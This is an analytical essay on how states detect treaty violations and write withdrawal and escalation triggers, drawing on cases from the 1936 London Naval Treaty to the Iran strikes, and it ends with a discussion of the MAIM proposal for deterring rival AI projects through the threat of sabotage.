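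The legality of the long-range tests therefore depended on what Russia intended to do with the missile. If Russia had really planned to put it on ships, the tests would have been lawful, but they would have looked the same to a satellite. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explains that putting the missile on a mobile ground launcher settled the matter, because the missile had already flown too far in earlier tests. An observer had to follow the programme for years to connect the two.

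The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Russia denied the charge, made counter-accusations, and finished the test programme in 2015. American officials did not name the missile in public until November 2017, and by the end of 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions armed with it. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty that August.

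Russia has never admitted the violation. The U.S. State Department (2018) says it gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the launcher vehicle's designation. Most of the public case still consists of summaries by American officials, which are harder for outsiders to trust after the mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons. But the American account is much more likely than the denial, because it is detailed and two very different administrations consistently reached the same finding.

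The Obama administration had good enough evidence to confront Russia at least two years before testing ended, so detection was not the main problem. The United States stayed in the treaty for six years after first confronting Russia. It had sensible reasons to wait, since Russia might have returned to compliance and European allies needed persuading. But by the time it left, Russia had deployed the missiles, and withdrawal freed Russia from the treaty's limit without removing any of them.

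### North Korea's two withdrawal notices

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992, and inspectors soon found discrepancies in its account of its nuclear material. They asked to take samples at two waste sites, but North Korea refused (International Peace Institute, 2010). The IAEA then demanded a special inspection, a power it had never used for this purpose. On 12 March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty in three months.

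This exchange resembles the demand for assurance in commercial law. Inspectors stated their grounds and asked for evidence, and they learned more from North Korea's refusal than from the original discrepancy. The response was mild. On 1 April the IAEA (1993) formally found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. In May the Security Council voted to "invite" it to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. According to a United Nations account, the United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. An agreement the following year froze its plutonium production in return for energy supplies.

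North Korea gave its second notice on 10 January 2003, ten days after it had expelled the inspectors. It claimed that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day. In the same statement, which PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) reported, North Korea falsely said that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons", though its commitment to withdraw was real.

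Many observers took neither part of North Korea's 2003 announcement at face value. RFE/RL called it part of a "tried-and-true pattern" of brinkmanship, because North Korea had given notice of withdrawal in 1993 and won concessions. That inference was reasonable, but it meant that an earlier bluff, or what looked like one, made people doubt a real withdrawal ten years later. The expulsion of the inspectors was better evidence than the announcement, since a state that only wanted a deal could have kept them in place as a bargaining chip.

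North Korea began talks with China, the United States and three other governments in August 2003. In February 2005 it announced that it had made nuclear weapons, and on 9 October 2006 it tested one. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but North Korea had already done what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to prevent. It has since tested five more times.

Problems with the evidence only partly explain the delay. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, so an attack on the reactor might have started a war that killed a great many people. The United States was also preparing to invade Iraq in the same months. It went to war with Iraq, which had readmitted inspectors, and negotiated with North Korea, which had expelled them. Evidence of a weapons programme alone would have justified the reverse. The expected harm from a war explains the choice better.

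### Iran, where the preparations were visible

Iran has always said its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Iran's 2015 deal with six world powers capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the cap.

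The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

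American intelligence had drawn a similar distinction. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. On the evidence ladder, Iran had declared peaceful intentions and gone very far in its preparations, but nobody had publicly shown that it had committed the forbidden act.

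Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the twelve-day war. They bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. They attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war in which they killed Khamenei and once more struck nuclear sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The intense fighting wound down in April, but by mid-November there was no agreement to limit Iran's nuclear work.

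#### The case for the strikes

The attackers' argument depends on how little time would have remained after Iran visibly decided to build a bomb. Uranium at 60 per cent needs perhaps a few weeks of further enrichment, and by the IAEA's conversion times, making the bomb parts would take only weeks more. A government that waited for proof might have had no time to act on it. Israel's government also claimed to have intelligence that Iran had begun work on the weapon itself. If that was true, American assessments were out of date.

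Iran's secrecy helped this argument. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. The bombing prevented the visit, and Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or condition. In November 2026 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, defended the second war by saying that the easiest course for the president would have been to ignore the problem and leave it to a successor. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* (2026) quotes him defining victory as Iran never having a nuclear weapon.

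The attackers can also point to results. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025.

#### The case against

Critics of the strikes point out that the American assessment found no decision to build a weapon. They also object that the strikes destroyed the best means of discovering such a decision. Inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). If Iran had started to enrich its declared stock to weapons grade at a declared plant, the inspectors would have had a good chance of seeing it. The UN High-level Panel's reading of the law also counts against the attackers, since a capability is not an imminent attack.

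Since the strikes, the IAEA has not been able to say where the 440.9 kilograms are, or what has become of more than 8,500 kilograms of less enriched uranium. In September 2026 its board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its obligations, the first such referral in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but not the bombed sites. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not return to those sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected the agency wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked.

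Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that a failure to verify Iran's uranium is not evidence that it has been diverted. The uranium may be under rubble. But a government that fears an Iranian bomb now has to plan for the possibility that it is somewhere else.

The second war is harder to defend than the first on the evidence available. By February 2026 inspectors could no longer track the stockpile, and Israel and the United States had helped cause this by bombing the sites where it was kept. Supporters of the war can fairly answer that Iran could have reduced the uncertainty at any time by letting inspectors in. Iran said it would not do so while the American president was threatening to bomb the same sites again, and its refusal gave the United States a reason to keep threatening.

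Based on what was known by mid-November 2026, the strikes seem to have stopped work at the known sites but left much less known about the rest. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends on facts that are still hidden, above all whether Iran has a small enrichment plant that survived and people willing to use it.

### Comparing the errors

What the suspected states said about themselves was a poor guide in all these cases, and it did not err in a consistent direction.

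| Case | The state's claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles | Mass production of ICBMs | Four launchers in mid-1961 |
| Iraq | No banned weapons | True of stockpiles |
| Soviet biological weapons | Compliance | False |
| Russian 9M729 | Compliance | False, on American evidence |
| North Korea, 2003 | Leaving the treaty, but no plan for weapons | It left, and tested a weapon in 2006 |
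| Iran | A peaceful programme | Unresolved |

Iraq and the Soviet Union issued much the same denial, and only Iraq's was true. A state gives up nothing by issuing such a denial, so these two carried almost no information. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was more informative because North Korea gave up the treaty's protection and its claim to be a normal member.

The false alarms came from confusing what a rival wanted with what it had. Khrushchev probably did want a large missile force, which his successors built, and Saddam probably did want his weapons back. Both mistakes were about what weapons already existed, which a government can sometimes check. American analysts corrected their missile gap estimates within about a year of getting the first usable satellite pictures. Inspectors might have corrected the mistake about Iraq with a few more months, though some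 officials in Washington had already decided that a failure to find weapons would show only that Iraq had hidden them well.

Among the missed threats, only the Soviet biological programme was chiefly a failure of detection. The United States knew about the 9M729 years before Russia deployed it, and North Korea publicly announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Better monitoring would have given governments more time in those two cases, but they might well have spent it on further discussion. The main obstacle was that they had no response they were willing to carry out.

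Acting on a false threat sometimes did more harm than missing a real one. The invasion of Iraq led to a war that killed well over a hundred thousand people, while Soviet biological weapons were never used in battle. North Korea's bomb has not been used either, but it has made disarming the country by force far more dangerous, perhaps permanently.

These six cases can't show how often early or late responses fail. They are famous because something went wrong or a war followed, whereas suspicions that faded after a few questions didn't lead to inquiries. Hindsight also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. An analyst who dismissed threats because nobody had seen the missiles or factories would have been right about the missile gap in 1959 but badly wrong about Soviet germ warfare in 1979.

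It is hardest to know what would have happened if states had responded differently. If the United States had left Saddam in power, sanctions might have collapsed and he might have rebuilt his arsenal. If it had bombed North Korea's reactor in 2003, it might have prevented the 2006 nuclear test or started a second Korean War. If Israel had not attacked Iran in June 2025, inspectors might now know where Iran's uranium is, or Iran might have turned it into a bomb too quickly for anyone to stop, even with inspectors watching.

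## How have arms control treaties written their triggers?

Governments can settle part of this argument in advance by agreeing in a treaty which events release them from its limits, who decides whether one has occurred, and how long they must then wait before exceeding them. Britain, the United States and France did this in 1936, when they drafted naval limits that Japan, a major rival, refused to accept.

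### The escalator clause

In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which held its battle fleet below the British and American ones. In January 1936, it walked out of the talks on a successor. The other three powers signed the London Naval Treaty anyway and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons. This limit would leave them exposed if Japan built much larger ships, so they added Article 25, known as the escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty "authorized, constructed, or acquired" a ship over the limits, each party could depart from the limits as far as it thought its security required. The party first had to tell the others exactly how far it meant to go and why, consult them, and wait three months.

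The word "authorized" let the parties respond to a decision to build ships before construction began. But they still had to learn of the decision, and Japan kept its naval plans secret.

The limit on gun calibre avoided this problem because its trigger was a missed deadline. The limit was 14 inches, but would rise to 16 if any of the Washington powers had not accepted it by April 1937. The US State Department telegram *500.A15A5/851a* describes a British plan to ask Japan for the necessary assurance. Japan did not give it, and the limit rose without anyone having to find out what guns Japan was making.

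In 1938 the three governments tried to make Article 25 work in much the same way. On 5 February their ambassadors in Tokyo asked about Japan's battleships. In its note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *TEXT OF NOTES* (1938), Britain requested a reply by 20 February and said that without the information and assurances it wanted, it would "be compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorised ships over the limits. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Japan had refused on 12 February and had also declined to discuss future limits (Hansard's *HC Deb 14 February 1938 vol 331 c1515*, 1938).

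The three governments already had some evidence, but no proof. According to an essay on the naval history site NavWeaps, the American attaché in Tokyo reported in January that Japan was building two battleships of considerably more than 35,000 tons. The British, French and German attachés guessed 45,000 tons, while their Soviet colleague thought the ships would barely exceed the limit. Johnson, in *500.A15A5 Construction/124*, reported from the American embassy in London that the French had told their partners they could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. On 8 March the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), in *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, also admitted that there was no "completely convincing evidence".

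Hull preferred to rely on Article 26, which let a party depart from its building programme if, in its own opinion, a change of circumstances materially affected its security. Japan's silence was plainly such a change, so nobody would have to prove anything about the ships. He gave way because the others wanted Article 25, but in *500.A15A5 Construction/133* he suggested covering the gap in the evidence by saying that Japan's refusal left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports. The published British note used nearly the same argument, according to *NAVY STRENGTH*, a report in the Waikato Times of 2 April 1938.

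#### How much the refusal proved

According to the same newspaper report, Japan's reason for keeping quiet was that a country with a weaker navy needs secrecy. Japan might have refused for that reason even if its battleships had been of ordinary size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attachés' reports made an observer 60 per cent sure that the ships were too big. If 95 per cent of governments with oversized ships would refuse to answer, and 50 per cent of governments without oversized ships would also refuse, the refusal raises the observer's confidence to 74 per cent.

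When Japan's ambassador in London then asked what assurances would satisfy the British, their answer left Japan less excuse for silence. According to Johnson's telegram, they wanted a statement that Japan had not built ships outside the limits, was not building them and had no present intention of doing so while the treaty lasted. Japan would also give maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and due warning of any change. It could have similar information in return, and nobody would need to publish the figures. Japan gave no assurance. If four-fifths of innocent governments would have answered this offer, the observer's belief should rise to about 88 per cent. Japan might still have stayed silent to keep the figures secret, because it would have had to give them to the navies it feared.

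The Times of London saw a "bare possibility" that the three-month wait would make escalation unnecessary, according to *NAVAL EXPANSION*, a news report from that April. But the Evening Post's *JAPAN NOT REPLYING* (1938) reported that Japan did not intend even to reply to the notes invoking the clause. On 30 June the three powers raised the tonnage limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain had wanted a lower tonnage limit and promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). Hull had wanted no upper limit.

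Their inference was correct. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in 1937. It carried 18.1-inch guns, and The Japan Times' *The stuff of legend* (2005) gives its displacement as 65,500 tons. Japan's refusal had helped the three governments judge that it was over the limit, but they could not tell from the refusal how far over. As late as October 1942, American naval intelligence put the ships at 35,000 tons.

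The delay did them little harm, because *Yamato* took more than four years to build. France feared that bigger battleships would spread to Germany and Italy, so it said it would stay within 35,000 tons until another European power exceeded that limit. The clause released each party separately, so France could make that choice without holding back the other two.

### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

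Most later arms control treaties let a party withdraw rather than adjust its limits. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, used the same test but required six months' notice.

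The withdrawing state judges for itself whether the test is met. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, partly because other states and groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were trying to. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recounts that President George W. Bush spoke of future attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. So the extraordinary event was largely a danger that the United States expected from third parties, and Russia had done nothing to cause it. Russia called the decision a mistake but could not block it under the treaty.

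North Korea used the NPT's withdrawal clause in worse faith. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, points out that North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, after it had been caught violating the treaty. Requiring a state to explain its withdrawal does not prevent such misuse, because no body has to accept the explanation.

#### What a notice changes

A president can threaten for years to leave a treaty without changing any state's legal position. A notice of withdrawal is different because it has an author, a recipient and a date. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state withdraws by sending the other parties a written instrument, so they don't have to decide whether a speech was meant for voters. If the head of state, head of government or foreign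 minister has not signed the instrument, the other parties may ask for proof of the sender's authority. On 29 December 1934, the American government announced that it had received Japan's notice that day (US State Department, *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934*, 1934). The notice meant that the Washington treaty would end for all its members two years later and that they had to hold a conference within one year.

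A notice of withdrawal declares only an intention, and Helfer notes that a state can revoke it at any time before it takes effect, as South Africa and the Gambia did after announcing that they would leave the International Criminal Court. The Convention's provision on revocation does not cover suspending a notice, which North Korea did in 1993. That gap led to the dispute in 2003 over whether North Korea's notice period had to start again. A drafter could avoid such a dispute by stating that a notice must either run for its full period or lapse.

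During the notice period, the departing state remains bound by the treaty. Inspectors keep their rights, and exceeding a limit is still a breach. The other parties are bound too, but they can negotiate, go to the Security Council, plan their own response and make any preparations the treaty allows. When the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, both it and Russia used the time to prepare. The United States left on 13 June 2002. Russia declared the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement on nuclear warheads, and a day after that American contractors broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska.

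The NPT's three-month notice period for withdrawal is short compared with the time it takes to build a bomb. But a state can lawfully accumulate enriched uranium under inspection, give notice, and be free to turn it into weapons once the notice expires. In 2009 the Security Council promised in Resolution 1887 to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment and material to reserve the right to demand them back. These measures make withdrawal less attractive but do not give other states more time to respond.

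#### How long notice usually lasts

When a treaty allows withdrawal but names no notice period, the default under general treaty law is twelve months, according to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016). Huysmans and Crombez cite the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who found that more than half the agreements in her sample differ from that default. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines the notice periods that negotiators write into treaties, as well as the waiting periods that bar a party from leaving in a treaty's first years. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement and calculates that this is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in that study. Roughly seven in ten of them therefore require more than four months. The NPT is near the short end of the range.

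That ranking shows what is usual, which may not be safe. Koremenos's research covers economic, environmental and human rights agreements as well as security ones, and a sudden departure from a fisheries agreement seldom puts anyone in danger. Helfer reports that, in her later work, treaties that face enforcement problems are more likely to have long notice periods. That makes sense, because the remaining parties need time to protect themselves. But a state that believes its survival is at stake will cheat rather than wait out a very long notice period, and the other parties will then get no notice.

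### Snapback

The drafters of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal wanted a trigger that Russia and China could not block. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear work, and Western governments feared that they would never get the sanctions back if Iran cheated, because any permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, turned the veto round. The procedure for restoring sanctions became known as snapback, and it worked as follows:

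1. A participant in the deal notified the Council of an issue that it believed to be "significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. Like any such resolution, it needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.
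4. If the Council did not adopt it, the old sanctions returned automatically at the end of the 30 days.

Before this, the deal provided for a complaint to a commission of its participants, with a possible appeal to ministers or an advisory panel. That process took about 35 days unless the participants agreed to extend it. Neither procedure required anyone to prove a breach to a neutral judge. A permanent member that had lost faith in Iran could start the countdown and then make sure it ran out.

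The power to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. That summer Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the expiry if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They started the snapback process by notifying the Council on 28 August. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes, with nine members against and two abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal for six more months failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September. Neither resolution came near the nine votes needed to pass, so nobody needed the reversed veto.

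Iran, Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned lawfully. They argue that the Europeans never completed the complaints procedure and had broken the deal themselves, for instance by keeping sanctions that they were due to lift in 2023. They say a state that disowns its obligations cannot use the rights that came with them. The Europeans reply that they began the complaints procedure in January 2020, after Iran had started exceeding the limits. The text of Resolution 2231 seems to support the Europeans' case better, since it requires only a participant's notification. But the opposing argument has some legal support, because the International Court of Justice counted Hungary's earlier breach against it in the dispute over the Danube dams.

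The United States had made a much weaker attempt in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It claimed the right to trigger snapback because Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and most countries ignored the sanctions that Washington declared restored. Even an automatic trigger depends on other governments accepting that it has been used. After September 2025, the European Union and Britain reimposed their own measures, while Russia and China said they would not treat the UN sanctions as binding.

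The expiry date also affected the Europeans' decision, because they would have lost the option if they had waited until November for better evidence. Iran had signed a new arrangement with inspectors in early September, and it treated the return of sanctions as the end of it. The Europeans may have been right to doubt that the arrangement would have led to anything, but anyone holding a power that expires is under pressure to use it by the deadline, whatever the evidence then shows.

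### Challenge inspections

A government can also respond to suspicion by requesting an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The 41-state executive council of the organisation that runs the convention can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive. But three quarters of the council must vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request, so the accused state's allies would struggle to block it.

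The inspected state may receive only 12 hours' warning before the team lands. It must soon begin recording the vehicles that leave the site, and must let inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival. It can cover equipment and remove papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must then make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts in some other way. This compromise, called managed access, deals with the innocent reason Japan gave for refusing in 1938, because a state can protect ordinary military secrets and still address the inspectors' doubts.

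The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would require at least 30 of its 51 council members to approve an inspection. Reluctant or undecided governments would therefore count against an inspection for a suspected nuclear test, whereas they count in favour of one for chemical weapons.

No state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in almost thirty years, despite many public accusations. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a site. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused state gains a clean report that it may not deserve. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some cheating. But diplomats have come to see a request as too grave an accusation to make over a mere doubt, even though the convention provides these inspections to resolve doubts. Regular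 inspections of declared sites avoid this problem because they don't require an accusation.

### Promises that depend on a rival

A state can also attach a trigger to a unilateral pledge of restraint. In 2019, as the INF Treaty collapsed, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not place missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American missiles of that kind appeared there. NATO governments dismissed the pledge because, they said, Russia had already deployed such a missile, the 9M729.

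In April 2024 the United States took Typhon, a launcher that can fire missiles of those ranges, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. It also announced that it would station such missiles in Germany from 2026. On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry said that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it.

Russia had some basis for this in Asia. In Europe it was responding mainly to a plan, because the missiles for Germany had not arrived. Under Putin's original formula, a launcher in the Philippines would have released Russia only in that region. No one had defined a region or said whether a launcher brought for an exercise counted as deployed. Russia alone decided both questions, and it gave no notice period. It had already fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro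 in November 2024, and it could describe that launch as a test.

A conditional offer takes effect only if the other side accepts it. In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia would observe the limits of New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, for a year after its expiry if the United States did the same. President Trump declined the proposal, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Such pledges are quick to make and easy to drop, so they can help keep things calm for a few months but are a poor basis for planning a decade ahead.

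### Precise and vague triggers

| Clause | What sets it off | Who judges | Delay before the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| London escalator clause | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship over the limits | Each party | Three months |
| NPT withdrawal | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | The departing state | Three months |
| ABM Treaty withdrawal | The same | The departing state | Six months |
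| Iran snapback | Significant non-performance | Any participant, unless the Council votes to keep sanctions lifted | 30 days, after a complaints procedure |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Doubt about compliance | Any member, unless three quarters of the council object | Days |
| Russia's missile pledge | American missiles in a region | Russia | None |

A numerical limit makes a violation easier to recognise, but it also lets a rival see how far it can go. The Washington treaty, which was meant to stop a naval arms race, counted a warship as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. The major navies then built dozens of cruisers at or near 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, so the treaty helped start a new race in cruisers. Decades later, Russia tested its RS-26 missile once at slightly over 5,500 kilometres, the INF Treaty's upper limit. This allowed Russia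 to class the missile as intercontinental, although later tests covered much shorter distances.

Iran exploited the lack of graduated penalties in its nuclear deal. From May 2019 it exceeded the deal's limits in small steps and announced most of them beforehand. Each step clearly breached a numerical limit, but the deal's snapback mechanism could only restore all the old UN sanctions. No single step seemed serious enough to justify that, and the Europeans waited more than six years to use it. A range of penalties, starting with one as small as suspending a trade licence, would have given them a proportionate response in 2019.

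Vague wording covers conduct that the drafters did not foresee. Nobody in 1968 could have listed every event that might force a state to leave the NPT. But vague wording also protects a state that is looking for an excuse, especially if that state decides whether its own excuse qualifies. Negotiators have usually accepted this risk to get states to join, and have tried to limit it by requiring written reasons and a delay. The delay is more useful, since a dishonest government can always invent reasons.

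Attachés' reports and an unanswered question were enough evidence to invoke the London clause because the response it allowed was mild. A mistaken inference in 1938 would have released three navies from a tonnage limit and perhaps hastened a battleship race. The same evidence would have been far too weak to justify bombing the shipyard at Kure, where *Yamato* was being built.

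## When might states act against a rival's AI project?

No treaty limits AI projects, so a government that wanted to stop a rival's project would have to decide for itself what would trigger a response and convince the rival that it would act. The best-known proposal for this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published it in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

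Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even undermine their nuclear deterrents. They argue that promises of peaceful use would not reassure the rivals, who would treat the project as an imminent threat and try to disable it before it succeeded. A government that expected this would have less reason to race ahead.

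MAIM is partly a prediction that states will threaten sabotage because they can carry it out. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. MAIM is also a recommendation that governments keep AI projects visible and vulnerable, build data centres away from towns, tell each other what they would not tolerate, and gradually add inspections.

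### From spying to missile strikes

A government following MAIM would start with mild interference and escalate only if the rival carried on. Critics have found weaknesses at every step.

| Step | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | To learn how far the rival has got | The same spying can steal the rival's methods and speed up the race |
| Covert interference with training | To spoil the model without an open attack | Developers track training closely and can go back to an earlier saved copy |
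| Cyberattack on hardware | To destroy chips or other equipment | Operators can cut the power before the damage spreads |
| Missile strikes | To destroy data centres and their power supply | An open attack could start a war, and the rival can rebuild |
| Attacks on other targets | To punish the rival state | The risk of uncontrolled escalation is much higher |

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. He points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have hit. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three RAND researchers whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or presses on and is sabotaged. If the losses are about the same, even a small chance of success is a reason to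 press on.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the methods that other states feared most. They also see early sabotage as a way for a state to show that it objects and is willing to go further. This works only if the rival recognises the sabotage. If engineers mistake the sabotage for a software fault, they will fix it and restart the training run.

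Their next step is weaker. They say that if a rival refuses to negotiate and hardens its project against attack, other states will have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions". But a state with peaceful aims would also protect its data centres after an act of sabotage. Suppose 90 per cent of aggressive states and 70 per cent of peaceful ones would do so. An observer who was 20 per cent sure that the rival was aggressive should become only 24 per cent sure after seeing it protect its data centres.

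### Fully automated research as the trigger

Hendrycks proposes a red line at fully automated AI research, which he and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion". He gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing such research together. Using AI to assist human researchers or building a large data centre would not cross the line. The trigger is therefore the automated research itself rather than preparation for it.

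The fear is that automated AI research could turn a short lead into a long one. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* argues that a country may never gain a dominant lead, since China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that automated its research might speed it up enough to reach superintelligence and leave its rivals far behind. If China trailed by three months and automation made American research ten times faster, the United States would make as much progress as it used to make in 30 months before China automated its own research.

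Hendrycks and Khoja cite statements by company leaders as evidence that this danger is real. They write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has written that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has discussed what would follow if AI could do a decade of research in a year or a month.

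Both remarks describe what might happen, and neither commits a company to a date or a method. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong about what automated research would achieve. Their argument doesn't require the speakers to be sincere, and they don't propose attacking anyone over the remarks. The argument is a reason to watch the companies closely, but the remarks would be poor evidence that any company had crossed the line.

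### How clear does a red line have to be?

In its essay, MIRI objects that nobody could say exactly when a developer had crossed a line drawn at automating AI research. AI systems already do part of this research, and developers can hand over a little more each month. Strategists call this salami slicing, because no single slice seems to justify a response. A model that gets better at programming also tends to get better at AI research, whether or not its developer intended that. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this uncertainty with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise a missile launch.

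Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with ambiguous lines. American generals have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Similarly, governments could start with loose warnings about AI and make them more precise through regular talks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some terms, such as "AGI", would be too vague to deter anyone.

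Delaney, who has since reviewed the debate in more detail, adds an example from air defence. No one has defined what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. This supports the claim that vague threats can deter. However, an air force can see a jet cross a border, and a country knows when its power grid has failed. A government watching an AI company might be unsure both where the line was and whether anything had happened.

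But Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy on cyberattacks as a reason China might not dare to sabotage a data centre in the United States. If the threat of nuclear retaliation is vague enough to protect the power grid, it may protect AI projects as well.

### Could a rival see the line being crossed?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China would often misread each other's progress. Counts of chips and data centres can miss advances in software. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its American counterparts. Senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them.

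Arnold describes how this could lead to a false alarm. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States sabotages the project and China retaliates. In his example of a missed threat, American spies fail to notice that Chinese researchers have adopted a powerful new design.

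Research spread over many laboratories and sites would stretch intelligence agencies further. Espionage could also raise tensions, since the target can't tell a spy who wants to monitor its progress from one who wants to steal its technology. A state that expected sabotage would have a reason to understate its progress, perhaps with false information, so its modest public claims would not reassure its rivals.

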